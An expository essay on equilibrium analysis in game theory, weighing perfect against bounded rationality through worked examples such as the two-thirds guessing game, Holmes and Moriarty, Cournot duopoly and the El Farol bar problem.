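# Bounded and perfect rationality in games: the case for and against equilibrium analysis

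## Games, equilibrium and what the standard assumptions say

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Firms that set prices against each other, bidders at an auction and drivers who meet at a crossing all play games in this sense. To predict what players will do, economists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, wrote that economists apply it more often than any other game-theoretic tool, and then asked why anyone should expect players to end up in one.

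The case for equilibrium analysis depends partly on how well people reason. Perfect deductive rationality is the ability to derive the best action from a fully specified problem by faultless logic, instantly and without effort. Bounded rationality is choice by agents with limited knowledge, memory and ability to calculate. Real people are boundedly rational, which hardly anyone in the dispute denies. The two sides disagree about how much this weakens equilibrium analysis.

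### The parts of a game

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game as a list of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies. The players choose independently, without communicating or forming coalitions.

A strategy is a complete plan, which in chess would specify a reply to every position that could come up. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, traces the idea to the mathematicians Émile Borel and John von Neumann in the 1920s and explains why it mattered. Because a strategy covers everything a player might see, players can choose one before play begins, without seeing any of the others' choices. So even a long game with many turns can be written as a table, with everyone picking a strategy once and at the same time.

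Payoffs measure how much a player wants an outcome, and they need not be sums of money. When the economist Gordon Tullock objected that real players of a betting game would avoid the larger gamble, Myerson answered that this called for a second model with different payoffs but did not require changing the theory.

Before choosing, a player has a conjecture, which is a probability distribution over what the other players will do. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given that conjecture. A rational player plays a best response to whatever conjecture he or she holds, and so can be badly wrong about everybody else. In a Nash equilibrium, the players' conjectures are also correct. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no single player could gain by switching while the others keep theirs.

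### When no definite choice is stable

In some games, no combination of definite choices passes that test. In the table below, Row picks a line and Column picks a column, and Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

When Row plays Up and Column plays Left, Row gets 4, while Column gets nothing and would rather play Right. If Column plays Right, Row prefers Down. If Row plays Down, Column prefers Left, and if Column plays Left, Row prefers Up again, so in each of the four outcomes one player would rather switch.

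The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. Suppose Column plays Left with probability q. Row then earns 4q on average from Up and 1 − q from Down. If one action earned more, Row would always play it, Column would respond, and Row would then want to switch. Row is therefore willing to mix only if 4q = 1 − q, which gives q = 0.2. Suppose Row plays Up with probability p. Column gets 1 from Left when Row plays Down, so Left earns 1 − p on average, while Right earns p. Column is willing to mix only if these are equal, which gives p = 0.5. In equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left a fifth of the time, with average payoffs of 0.8 for Row and 0.5 for Column.

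Oddly, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs rather than their own. If Row's payoff from Up and Left rises from 4 to 9, Column's probability of playing Left falls to 0.1, but Row still plays Up exactly half the time.

Nash stated the general condition behind the calculation: in equilibrium, a player uses an action only if it is optimal against what the others do, so all the actions in a player's mix must do equally well. He also proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, once mixed strategies are allowed. The proof takes any set of mixed strategies, one for each player, and shifts each player's probability towards actions that would do better than the current mix. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged. With those strategies, no player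 can gain by switching actions, so they form an equilibrium. The proof does not require that actual players could find it.

At equilibrium Up and Down are equally good for Row, so it is unclear why Row would randomize at exactly 0.5. Game theorists read mixed strategies in two ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) treats the choice between them as controversial. On one reading, Row tosses a coin to be unpredictable. On the other, Row makes a definite choice and the 0.5 describes Column's uncertainty about it. Aumann takes the second view, as does Myerson, who follows the economist John Harsanyi. In their account, Row acts on a small private consideration left out of the model, and Column, who cannot observe it, can do no better than even odds. An equilibrium of this kind describes the players' conjectures more than their actions.

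### Correlated equilibrium

Players in a Nash equilibrium randomize independently, but drivers at a crossing can do better than that. In *NETS 412*, a set of lecture notes on algorithmic game theory, Roth (2017) describes two drivers who each choose whether to stop or go. A driver who stops gets 0, a driver who goes alone gets 1, and if both go, each gets −100. In two of the three Nash equilibria, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each driver stops with probability 100/101, which gives both an average payoff of 0 and leads to a collision about once in ten thousand meetings.

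A traffic light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, with each driver getting green half the time, gives both an average payoff of 0.5 and no collisions. Nobody has to enforce it, because a driver who sees red knows the other will go and does best by stopping, while a driver who sees green knows the other will stop and does best by going. This is a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play, possibly guided by a shared signal, in which nobody gains by departing from the action recommended to them. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which the recommendations are independent of each other.

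The recommendations can also be private. Aumann uses the game of chicken, in which each player yields or pushes on. If both yield, they get 6 each. If only one pushes, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both push, they get nothing. A referee chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, and tells each player only their own part. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or to push, so obeying earns 4 on average and disobeying earns 3.5. A player told to push knows that the other will yield, so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. Both players therefore obey, and each averages 5. The mixed Nash equilibrium gives each of them only 4⅔, and no lottery over the game's Nash equilibria gives both players 5.

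### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, though they may not know that the others know it. It is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The difference can change what people do, as in a story from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001).

At the end of a picnic, two of the diners, Anna and Ben, have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face except their own, so everyone knows that at least one person is messy. But Anna does not know that Ben knows this, because as far as she knows, her own face is clean and Ben sees only clean faces. The cook then announces that at least one person has sauce on their face, and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. He rings once, and nobody moves. Anna reasons that if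 she were clean, Ben would have seen no sauce, concluded that he was the messy one, and wiped his face. He did not, so she must be messy. Ben reasons the same way, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

The cook told them only what each already knew, but his announcement made it common knowledge, which was enough to start the deduction. The deduction also depends on Anna trusting Ben to reason. If he might just be slow, she can't learn anything from his stillness at the first ring.

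### Deduction at work: two thirds of the average

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports laboratory experiments on a simple game in which a player's best choice also depends on how other people reason. Everyone in a large group writes down a number from 0 to 100. Whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize, which is split if there is a tie.

The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7. A guess above 66.7 therefore never does better than 66.7 and sometimes does worse, so a player can rule out all such guesses. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target cannot exceed two thirds of that, or 44.4, and the player can rule out guesses above 44.4 too. The next limit is 29.6, then 19.8, and so on. Each further round requires the player to believe a little more about how the others reason.

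| Round | Highest guess left | What a player must believe to get this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | Nothing about the others |
| 2 | 44.4 | The others are rational |
| 3 | 29.6 | The others are rational, and believe that everyone else is |
| 4 | 19.8 | All of that, and that the others believe it of each other too |

After n rounds the limit is 100 × (2/3)ⁿ. Twelve rounds bring it below 1, but no finite number brings it to 0. Reaching 0 requires common knowledge of rationality: all players are rational, all know this, all know that all know it, and so on without end. Everyone guessing 0 is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, because if the highest guess anyone might make were above 0, whoever made it could improve their chances by guessing lower.

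"Rational" means slightly more in this table than in the definition above. A player who is certain that everyone else will write 100 wins with 90 just as surely as with 60, so 90 is a best response to that (strange) conjecture. Guesses above 66.7 are only *weakly* dominated, meaning that 66.7 does at least as well whatever the others write, and better in some cases. Ruling them out requires players who are also cautious enough to avoid a guess that can do worse than 66.7 but never better. If players instead lost money in proportion to their distance from the target, 66.7 would do better than every higher guess whatever the others wrote, and rationality as defined above would be enough.

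Small changes in the rules can change both the equilibria and the reasoning needed to reach them. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is safe whatever a player believes about the opponent. Nagel notes that if a large group may choose only whole numbers, everyone choosing 1 is a second equilibrium. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of actions that are never a best response. In *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games*, Seel and Tsakas (2017) worked out how the rationalizable guesses vary with the fraction, the number of players and the numbers allowed.

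In Nagel's two-thirds sessions, nobody guessed 0 in the first round, and the average guess was about 37. The winning number was two-thirds of that, or about 24, so a player who had reasoned all the way to the equilibrium guess of 0 would have lost.

### Five assumptions, usually sold together

When economists say that rational players will be in equilibrium, they normally have several separate things in mind.

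1. Players maximize. Each chooses a best response to his or her conjecture. Myerson, who defends the assumption, grants that experiments regularly find people violating it.

2. They know the game: who is playing, what everyone can do, and what everyone wants. Usually this is common knowledge. Myerson derives it from a kind of respect for the people under study. If they are at least as well informed as the analyst, they know the analyst's model. The analyst knows that they know it, so they must know that as well, and so on up. Players may still be unsure of each other's private information, provided the model describes what they are unsure about.

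3. They can calculate without limit. Nash himself had doubts on the practical side. He solved a three-player poker game with one-card hands, and warned that anything much more complex might yield only to approximate computation.

4. They know that the others are like this too, and that the others know it, and so on. This is what drives the guessing game towards 0.

5. Their expectations of each other are correct. What each player expects the others to do is what the others in fact do, or, in a mixed equilibrium, matches the probabilities with which they do it.

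The fifth assumption does not follow from the other four. Without the traffic light, the first driver goes because she expects the second to stop. She thinks he will stop because he expects her to go, and she thinks he expects this because he has worked out that she expects him to stop. Her beliefs are consistent with everyone maximizing and believing that everyone else maximizes. The second driver holds the same beliefs with the roles reversed, so he goes too. They crash even though both are rational, know the game, have made no error in logic and are right to think the other rational.

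The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic game theory explains that common belief in rationality rules out the strategies removed by repeated elimination. It does not generally lead players to a Nash equilibrium. This is hard to see in the guessing game, because elimination leaves a single number there, and a player who works through all the rounds knows what everyone else will write. In the crossing game, elimination doesn't remove any strategies.

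One possible reply is that each player expects the equilibrium because the other does. Aumann found this "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling", even for games with only one equilibrium. He allowed that equilibrium makes sense if for some reason each player knows what the others will do, but he thought this a restrictive assumption.

Critics such as the economists Herbert Simon and W. Brian Arthur hold that in a complicated situation nobody can count on the others to be perfectly rational, so players have no reliable premise from which to deduce what to do. Some defenders of equilibrium answer that it requires far less shared reasoning than the critics suppose. Others think it requires none, because learning or natural selection can bring players to equilibrium even if they never reason about each other. Other theorists drop the assumption of perfect rationality and build the players'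 limits into the model.

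## Why a player may be unable to count on others' rationality

Part of the critics' case is nearly as old as game theory. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later wrote the field's founding book with John von Neumann, published a study of economic forecasting. MacTutor's *Oskar Morgenstern* quotes him recalling that its subject was the "difficulties and virtual impossibilities of prediction". One difficulty is that the people whose behaviour an economist wants to predict are also making predictions. Morgenstern illustrated this with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story.

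### Holmes and Moriarty

Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, from where he can escape to the Continent. As the train pulls out, he sees his enemy Moriarty on the platform and assumes that Moriarty will hire a special train and overtake him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. Each man must choose where to get off without knowing the other's choice, and if they choose the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

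Holmes wants to reach Dover, so Moriarty will go there, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and get off at Canterbury too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover. Moriarty can work that out as well. Morgenstern's 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* follows this reasoning for a few steps and then abandons it. In the passage that *Wrestling with Complexity* (2013) reproduces, Morgenstern concluded that "from so much thinking, there would have come no action", or else the less intelligent man might as well have surrendered at the station in London.

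Morgenstern returned to the example in a 1935 essay on perfect foresight, which economists often assumed when they described an economy in equilibrium. He argued that if Holmes and Moriarty both had perfect foresight, no amount of knowledge would end the chain, and one of them would have to break it by an arbitrary decision. Two years later the economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out that equilibrium requires people's expectations to be correct, but doesn't require anyone to foresee everything. This weakens Morgenstern's objection, though it doesn't explain how those expectations become correct.

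Von Neumann and Morgenstern had an answer to the puzzle by 1944, when their book came out. *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* (Carter, 1988) sets out the payoffs they gave to Moriarty, which Holmes tries to minimize.

| | Holmes gets off at Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty gets off at Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

In equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4. They meet 48% of the time. Holmes reaches the Continent 16% of the time, and 36% of the time he is safe for the moment but still in England. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in a footnote that Holmes is therefore as good as 48% dead when his train leaves London. Carter objected that these are only the odds before the journey, and that Holmes will end up either alive or dead.

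Randomizing stops the chain here. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4, Moriarty averages 40 whichever station he picks, so Holmes doesn't need to predict him. But this protection depends on the game having two players with exactly opposed interests. In other games, an equilibrium strategy may do badly when the other players don't follow theirs. In the earlier game with Up and Down, Row's equilibrium strategy is to play each half the time, for an average of 0.8. If Column always plays Right, the same strategy earns Row only 0.5.

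### Simon's objection

Herbert Simon read von Neumann and Morgenstern's book and drew a different lesson from it than most game theorists did. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, printed parts of a letter in which Simon explained why. The great contribution of the book, Simon wrote, was to show that rationality became "irremediably ill-defined" once players could try to outguess each other. He thought that economists needed a quite different framework, built on evidence about how people decide. (He and Rubinstein also disagreed about what economic models are for.)

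Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, distinguished two senses of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it is the right way to achieve a given goal in given circumstances. One of his examples is finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals. Given a list of foods with their prices and contents, this problem has one right answer, however a person reaches it. Behaviour is procedurally rational if it comes from an appropriate way of deciding, given what the person knows and can work out.

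The substantive sense of rationality is hard to apply to games because the other players' choices are part of each player's circumstances. Simon's main example is a market with only a few sellers, which the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed in the nineteenth century. Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price is 120 minus the total number of units they make. A firm earns most by making 40 units if its rival makes 40, but only 30 if its rival makes 60. Neither firm can find its most profitable output without assuming something about the other.

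Cournot assumed that each firm treats its rivals' observed output as fixed. Later economists proposed other assumptions. Simon objected that these were all assumptions about how firms make decisions, and that none could be derived from profit maximization. He called the problem "the permanent and ineradicable scandal of economic theory", and thought game theory had only shown how deep it went. Simon (1978), in *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, added that game theory offered an embarrassing number of alternative solutions and no generally accepted way to choose among them.

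Simon's alternative was to study the procedures that people use. A central one is satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. A satisficing house seller, for example, has a price in mind, gradually adjusts it as offers come in, and takes the first offer above it. An optimizing seller would wait until the expected improvement in offers was less than the cost of waiting longer. Chess experts also satisfice, according to the studies Simon describes. They recognize familiar patterns, follow up a few promising ideas, and stop when they find a good enough move, seldom considering as many as 100 lines of play.

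Such a procedure can also spare people from outguessing each other. Simon mentions a 1939 paper reporting that firms often set prices by adding a fixed mark-up to their average direct costs. He takes no position on whether this was right. But a firm that prices this way doesn't need a theory of what its rivals expect, and it can change the mark-up if profits become unacceptable.

### Arthur's two reasons

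Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, gives two reasons why deduction breaks down in complicated situations. The more obvious is that people's ability to reason runs out. Anyone can find a perfect strategy for tic-tac-toe, but Arthur noted that this was not true of checkers, let alone chess or Go. (Computer scientists did solve checkers in 2007.)

Arthur's other reason is that players in a complicated situation cannot rely on each other to be perfectly rational, so they have to guess what the others will do. Because the others are guessing too, each player ends up forming beliefs about the others' beliefs. Deduction needs definite premises, and he argues that the players no longer share any. He calls such a problem "ill-defined".

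Other players' limited rationality would matter even to a perfectly rational player. A player with a perfect checkers program knows how to avoid losing, but she cannot know how her opponent will play without knowing whether the opponent has one too.

A player can reasonably doubt that others will act rationally even when a problem is easy. Simon describes experiments in which people try to predict a random sequence of 70% Xs and 30% Os. Always predicting X is right 70% of the time. Nearly everyone looks for a pattern instead and predicts X about 70% of the time, which makes them right only 58% of the time. The only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists.

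Arthur proposes that people rely on induction instead of deduction. He says they are only moderately good at logic but very good at recognizing patterns. So they form several working hypotheses about the situation, track how well each one predicts, and act on the one with the best record. They make deductions from that hypothesis, but only a few steps ahead. If it starts to fail, they switch to another or think of a new one. A chess player might suspect that her opponent is building up pawns in the centre, plan a few moves on that basis, and drop the idea when he does something else.

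Suppose, for example, that a group plays the two-thirds guessing game several times, and the averages in the first three rounds are 36, 24 and 17. One player has been tracking two hypotheses, that the average stays the same each round and that it falls by a third. "Stays the same" would have been off by 12 in the second round and by 7 in the third. "Falls by a third" would have been exactly right and then off by 1. So she expects the next average to be about 11.3 and guesses two thirds of that, about 7.6. But if everyone else reasons as she does, the average will be 7.6, and her prediction will be further off than in earlier rounds because the others used the same hypothesis.

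Arthur stresses that a player cannot know whether her hypothesis is correct. She keeps it because it has worked, and gives it up only after repeated failures. Whether a hypothesis succeeds depends partly on the other hypotheses in use, so Arthur compares them to species that evolve together. Sometimes only one set of hypotheses is consistent, and he expects beliefs to settle on it, in a standard equilibrium. More often, he thinks, there are many such sets, and behaviour may move among them without repeating itself.

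Arthur relies on earlier work in psychology for the claim that people reason this way. He tests the consequences in a computer model where 100 simulated people decide each week whether to visit a bar that may be crowded.

### The argument in steps

The objections of Morgenstern, Simon and Arthur fit together into a single argument:

1. In a game, a player's best action usually depends on what the others do.
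2. A player can deduce what the others will do only from premises about how they reason. The usual premise is that everyone is perfectly rational and counts on everyone else to be.
3. In complicated situations people are not perfectly rational, and the players know this about each other.
4. So a player cannot rely on the usual premise, and has to guess what the others will do.
5. The others are in the same position, so the player also has to guess at their guesses.
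6. Many different guesses are reasonable, and nothing in the description of the game singles one out.

It is easy to draw three different conclusions from this without noticing that they are different:

- People cannot compute the equilibrium.
- Even a perfect reasoner should not play the equilibrium against imperfect opponents.
- The problem has no rational solution at all.

When people cannot compute the equilibrium, the reason is their own limits, whatever they believe about each other. The equilibrium may still be the right answer, just as a chess position can have a best move that nobody can find. Nor does this inability explain much about the guessing game, in which the equilibrium takes a minute or two to work out. A player who has worked it out may still have good reason not to write 0.

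### Playing against imperfect opponents

In the guessing game, a player who expects the others in a large group to average 36 should write about 24. She rationally avoids the equilibrium choice of 0 because it is a poor response to what she expects, not because she lacks the reasoning power to find it.

A few careless players can change what everyone else should write. Suppose that a fifth of the group will write 50 without thinking, and that the rest are perfect reasoners who know this. If the reasoners all write the same number x, the average will be 10 + 0.8x. Two thirds of this average equals x when x is about 14, so the reasoners should write about 14.

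The careless players don't have to exist. If everyone in the group is a perfect reasoner, but each expects a fifth of the others to write 50, expects the rest to think the same way, and so on, they will all write 14. This is the situation Arthur has in mind, where people cannot count on others to be rational, whether or not the others are.

Doubts of this kind don't always matter. If one action is best whatever the others do, a player can take it and ignore them. Holmes can also protect himself by randomizing, but he can do better if he knows something about Moriarty. If he thinks Moriarty will go to Dover with a probability above 0.6, he should get off at Canterbury rather than randomize. In the story he gets off there, and Moriarty's train goes past.

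Simon raised a similar problem for "rational expectations" models, in which everyone's forecasts agree with the predictions of the economist's theory. He argued that, except in special cases, a rational person who knew everybody else was following this rule would have reason to recalculate. If the others recalculated too, they would all be trying to outguess each other again.

A defender of equilibrium can fairly reply that the reasoners in the example with the careless fifth are playing an equilibrium of a game that includes careless players. When the reasoners all write 14, each is making a best response to everyone else, including the people who write 50. The example counts heavily against predicting that real people will play the equilibrium of a game between perfect reasoners, but not against equilibrium as a method, provided that the analyst and the reasoners know how many careless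 players there are and what they do.

### Where the probabilities come from

The claim that the problem has no rational solution is much stronger. Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty as probabilities, have a direct answer to it. A player who doesn't know what the others will do can assign a probability to each possibility, as a farmer does with the weather, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. If the list of actions is finite, at least one such action always exists. On this view, step 6 shows only that reasonable players may have different beliefs and so act differently.

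Critics can ask what the probabilities are based on. The weather doesn't depend on what the farmer expects, but in a game the likelihoods are "endogenous", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* puts it, because players work them out by considering their opponents' payoffs and rationality. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, argues that this leaves a player with nothing to start from. To predict a rational opponent, I have to know what probabilities she assigns to my actions, and those depend on what she thinks I believe about her.

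Sugden objects that a circular chain of beliefs, even if consistent, cannot explain why a player holds one belief and not another. Sugden uses a coin-matching game, but the objection applies equally well to Holmes. Holmes could go to Dover because he expects Moriarty at Canterbury, and he could expect that because he thinks Moriarty expects him at Canterbury. Moriarty might expect Holmes at Canterbury if he thought Holmes expected him at Dover, and Holmes might expect Moriarty at Dover if he thought Moriarty expected him there. This leads back to Holmes going to Dover, and the chain can repeat for ever without a contradiction. But Holmes could start from another point in the same circle and justify getting off at Canterbury just as well.

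Aumann's theory avoids this by assuming a common prior, under which players' beliefs differ only because they have received different information. He argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Sugden replies that reason may allow such people to disagree even if it does not require them to. Aumann needs valid reasoning to lead from any body of information to exactly one set of beliefs, and Sugden considers this as much an act of faith as assuming that every game has a uniquely rational solution.

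The economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce do not assume a common prior. They let a player hold any beliefs giving zero probability to actions that are not rationalizable. In the Holmes game every action is rationalizable, so this restriction rules out no beliefs, and Holmes still has to settle on some probabilities.

Sugden also explains that a tempting argument for why reason must lead to equilibrium assumes from the start that each player has exactly one rational strategy. If that were true, and everyone could work out what those strategies were, each player could predict the others. The strategies would then have to be best responses to each other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium. Without that assumption, the argument doesn't show that reason must lead to equilibrium.

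A player with definite beliefs has a rational choice, as the Bayesian argues, but the critics are right that logic and the rules of the game may not be enough to supply those beliefs. This is consistent with Arthur, who says only that such problems have no *deductively* rational solution. His inductive reasoners still choose sensibly. They differ from Bayesians mainly in acting on one favoured hypothesis instead of weighing all of them together.

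Players can get their beliefs from experience, but Sugden excludes this by considering only games that people play once, with no past play to guide them. Someone who has read Nagel's results has good reason to expect a similar group of beginners to average about 37, but if everyone in the group has read them, the average will probably be different.

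## The El Farol bar problem, read both ways

People who play the same game every week can base their beliefs on what happened before. Arthur designed his bar problem to study what happens when they do this without knowing how the others make their forecasts, and he used it to support his case for induction. Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, used the same problem to defend equilibrium analysis.

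### Arthur's model

El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that used to offer Irish music on Thursday nights. In Arthur's model, 100 people decide each week whether to go. Those who go enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 people turn up, and otherwise would rather have stayed at home. Each person decides without talking to the others and knows only how many people came in past weeks.

Each person has a private set of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week". Every week goes like this:

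1. Each person picks whichever of their rules has the best record so far.
2. They go if that rule forecasts fewer than 60 people, and stay at home if it doesn't.
3. Everyone learns how many people went, and updates the records of all their rules, including the ones they didn't use.

Arthur gives sample attendance figures for the past fourteen weeks: 44, 78, 56, 15, 23, 67, 84, 34, 45, 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. He also lists seven possible rules for predicting attendance, whose forecasts for the next week vary widely.

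| Rule | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 35 | Go |
| 100 minus last week's number | 65 | Stay at home |
| Always 67 | 67 | Stay at home |
| Average of the last four weeks | 38 | Go |
| Trend over the last eight weeks | 29 | Go |
| Same as two weeks ago | 22 | Go |
| Same as five weeks ago | 76 | Stay at home |

(Arthur printed 49 for the four-week average, but that is the average of the last eight weeks. The decision is the same either way.)

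Suppose Carla and David both have the rules "same as last week" and "100 minus last week's number". Carla's third rule is "same as two weeks ago", and David's is "same as five weeks ago". To keep the arithmetic short, they judge each rule by how far it missed in the last four weeks. Arthur's program keeps a longer record, in which a miss counts for less as it gets older.

| Rule | Misses in the last four weeks | Average miss |
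|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 36, 16, 34, 13 | 24.8 |
| 100 minus last week's number | 16, 4, 22, 43 | 21.3 |
| Same as two weeks ago (Carla only) | 5, 20, 18, 21 | 16.0 |
| Same as five weeks ago (David only) | 27, 28, 12, 10 | 19.3 |

Carla's best rule forecasts that 22 people will come, so she goes, while David's forecasts 76, so he stays home. They have seen the same figures and reason the same way, but they choose from different rules.

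Now suppose 70 people turn up. Carla's rule missed by 48, which raises its average miss to 26.8. Her best rule is now "100 minus last week's number", which forecasts 30, so she goes again. David's rule missed by only 6, so he keeps it. It now forecasts 40, so this time he goes too.

### What happened in the simulations

Arthur wrote several dozen rules, made many copies of them, and gave each of his 100 simulated people a random set of, say, 6, 12 or 23. The rules and the starting figures then determined attendance in every later week, with no further randomness.

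Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average always converged to 60. On average, 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and 60% forecast fewer. Zambrano points out that these are the same result, because a person goes exactly when their rule forecasts fewer than 60. The split was stable, but the rules behind it never stopped changing, which Arthur compared to a forest that keeps its outline while its individual trees change.

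Arthur's explanation is that any imbalance corrects itself. If 70% of the rules in use forecast a crowd for a long time, only about 30 people would come each week. Rules that forecast about 30 would then build up good records, people would switch to them, and attendance would rise again. He thought it would be hard to make this argument exact. The argument also requires some variety in the rules, because if they all forecast fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week.

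Arthur expected much the same result if people could invent cleverer rules as they went along. Zambrano reports that Bruce Edmonds tried something similar in 1999, using a simulation in which the rules evolved and people could communicate, and that attendance still swung around 60.

### Why Arthur saw no deductive solution

Arthur's first reason is his general one: many different rules are reasonable, and nobody knows which ones the others are using.

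Arthur also argues that no forecast can be right if everyone holds it. If everyone expects fewer than 60 people, everyone goes, and if everyone expects more than 60, nobody does. In *The El Farol Bar Problem*, a later account on his website, he compares this to the paradox of the liar who says he is lying. He adds that he wanted a simple problem to illustrate an uncertainty that people cannot remove by reasoning, and was not quite after "solutions".

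### Zambrano's reply

Zambrano agrees that no definite number can be a correct forecast for everyone. But people can also forecast in probabilities, as in "there is an even chance that fewer than 60 will come", and everyone can hold a forecast like that and be right.

To show this, he turns the bar problem into a prediction game. Each player predicts attendance as a whole number from 0 to 100, and anyone who predicts below 60 counts as going to the bar. Players lose points according to how far their prediction is from the number who go. Like Arthur's simulated people, they ignore the effect of their own choice on the total.

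This game has no equilibrium in definite choices. Everyone is trying to predict the same total, so in such an equilibrium everyone would predict the same number. That number would always be wrong, because all 100 would go if it were below 60 and nobody would go if it were 60 or more.

The game does have equilibria in mixed strategies. A player who loses points in proportion to the error does best by naming the median, a number that attendance is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. If attendance will probably be below 60, everyone names a number below 60 and goes. If it will probably be 60 or more, nobody goes. Both cases contradict themselves, so in equilibrium the two outcomes must be equally likely, which makes 59 and 60 equally good numbers to name. Players who name 59 go, and players who name 60 stay at home. If all players mix in the same way, each names 59 with probability of about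 0.595, and attendance averages about 59.5.

Zambrano writes in his appendix that players mix between 60 and 61. This must be a slip, because under his counting rule nobody who names either number goes to the bar. The argument works with 59 and 60.

So Arthur was wrong, because a correct forecast that everyone can share does exist, and a good enough reasoner could deduce it. Arthur mentions this Nash equilibrium in his paper. In it, players mix their forecasts, predicting attendance above 60 in 40% of cases and below 60 in the rest. But he objected that this doesn't explain how people who reason realistically would get there. As in the game with Up and Down, players at the equilibrium also have no particular reason to mix in the right proportions.

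### From forecasting rules to equilibrium

Zambrano tries to explain how people could get there by treating Arthur's rules as a form of fictitious play, a model of learning in which a player expects the others to choose each action as often as they have in the past, and plays a best response to that. The version he uses gives recent weeks more weight. If each week counts half as much as the week after it, last week has a weight of about a half, the week before a quarter, and so on.

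Arthur's people choose the rule with the smallest weighted average miss. Suppose someone believed that next week would resemble some past week, with each past week's probability equal to its weight. Her *expected* miss for each rule would then equal its weighted average miss. So Arthur's people act exactly as if they held such beliefs and chose the best of their rules given those beliefs. In that sense they are rational players, even if their beliefs are poor.

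Zambrano next argues that people who learn in this way do not, on average, regret their choices in the long run. He uses a general theorem about regret to conclude that attendance approaches a correlated equilibrium. He then argues that correlated and Nash equilibria give the same attendance figures in the prediction game. If he is right, long-run attendance should look as if 100 people were playing a mixed equilibrium, although nobody in Arthur's program ever randomizes.

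Zambrano lists several things that this does not show:

- It does not show that players learn to predict each other's strategies, since they see only the totals.
- Nor does it show that they learn to predict how attendance will develop.
- Their beliefs do not settle down to an equilibrium.
- They do not end up using mixed strategies, and attendance is not truly random.

His claim is only about how often each attendance figure comes up over many weeks.

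### How well equilibrium fits the simulation

Zambrano also analysed a run of 10,000 weeks from Arthur's original program. The table compares that run with what would happen if everyone randomised independently each week, as in the equilibrium.

| | Arthur's program | Independent mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attendance | 59.07 | About 59.5 |
| Median attendance | 60 | 59 to 60 |
| Standard deviation | 12.8 | At most about 4.9 |
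| Times attendance crossed its median | 7,901 | About 5,000 |

The standard deviation measures how far attendance typically is from its average. It is the square root of 100 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 4.9, if 100 people each go independently with probability 0.6. If some people go more often than others but average attendance stays the same, the standard deviation is smaller.

Equilibrium therefore predicts average attendance correctly, but not how widely attendance varies. Weeks in which attendance is 13 away from the average are common in Arthur's program, but with independent mixing they would occur about once in a hundred weeks. Zambrano's theory correctly predicts that the swings never die out, but he does not compare their size with the size the equilibrium implies.

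The number of crossings is also far too high for chance. Crowded and quiet weeks usually alternated, so someone who noticed this could have gone after every crowded week, stayed home after every quiet one, and been right nearly four times out of five. If everyone were mixing independently, no pattern in the past figures would help anybody.

This mismatch points to a gap in the last step of Zambrano's proof. He argues that attendance is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold in both kinds of equilibrium, but that does not make the attendance figures the same. If attendance alternated between 47 and 72 each week, it would be below 60 exactly half the time and would average 59.5. Its standard deviation would be 12.5, and it would cross the median every week. This pattern is much closer to what Arthur's program produced than independent mixing is.

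Swings this large require little coordination. If everyone goes 60% of the time, an average correlation of only 0.06 between any two people's choices raises the standard deviation of attendance from 4.9 to 12.8, because the small correlations add up across the 4,950 pairs among 100 people.

### Why the swings are so wide

*A Paradox in Brian Arthur's Solution to His El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) argues that the problem lies in how people choose their rules. Arthur gave people a variety of rules so that their expectations would differ. But as people come to rely on the more accurate rules, their expectations become more alike, and they tend to go to the bar or stay home at the same time. The paper concludes that Arthur's method is a poor solution to congestion, although it can work if people judge their rules by a subjective rather than objective measure of performance.

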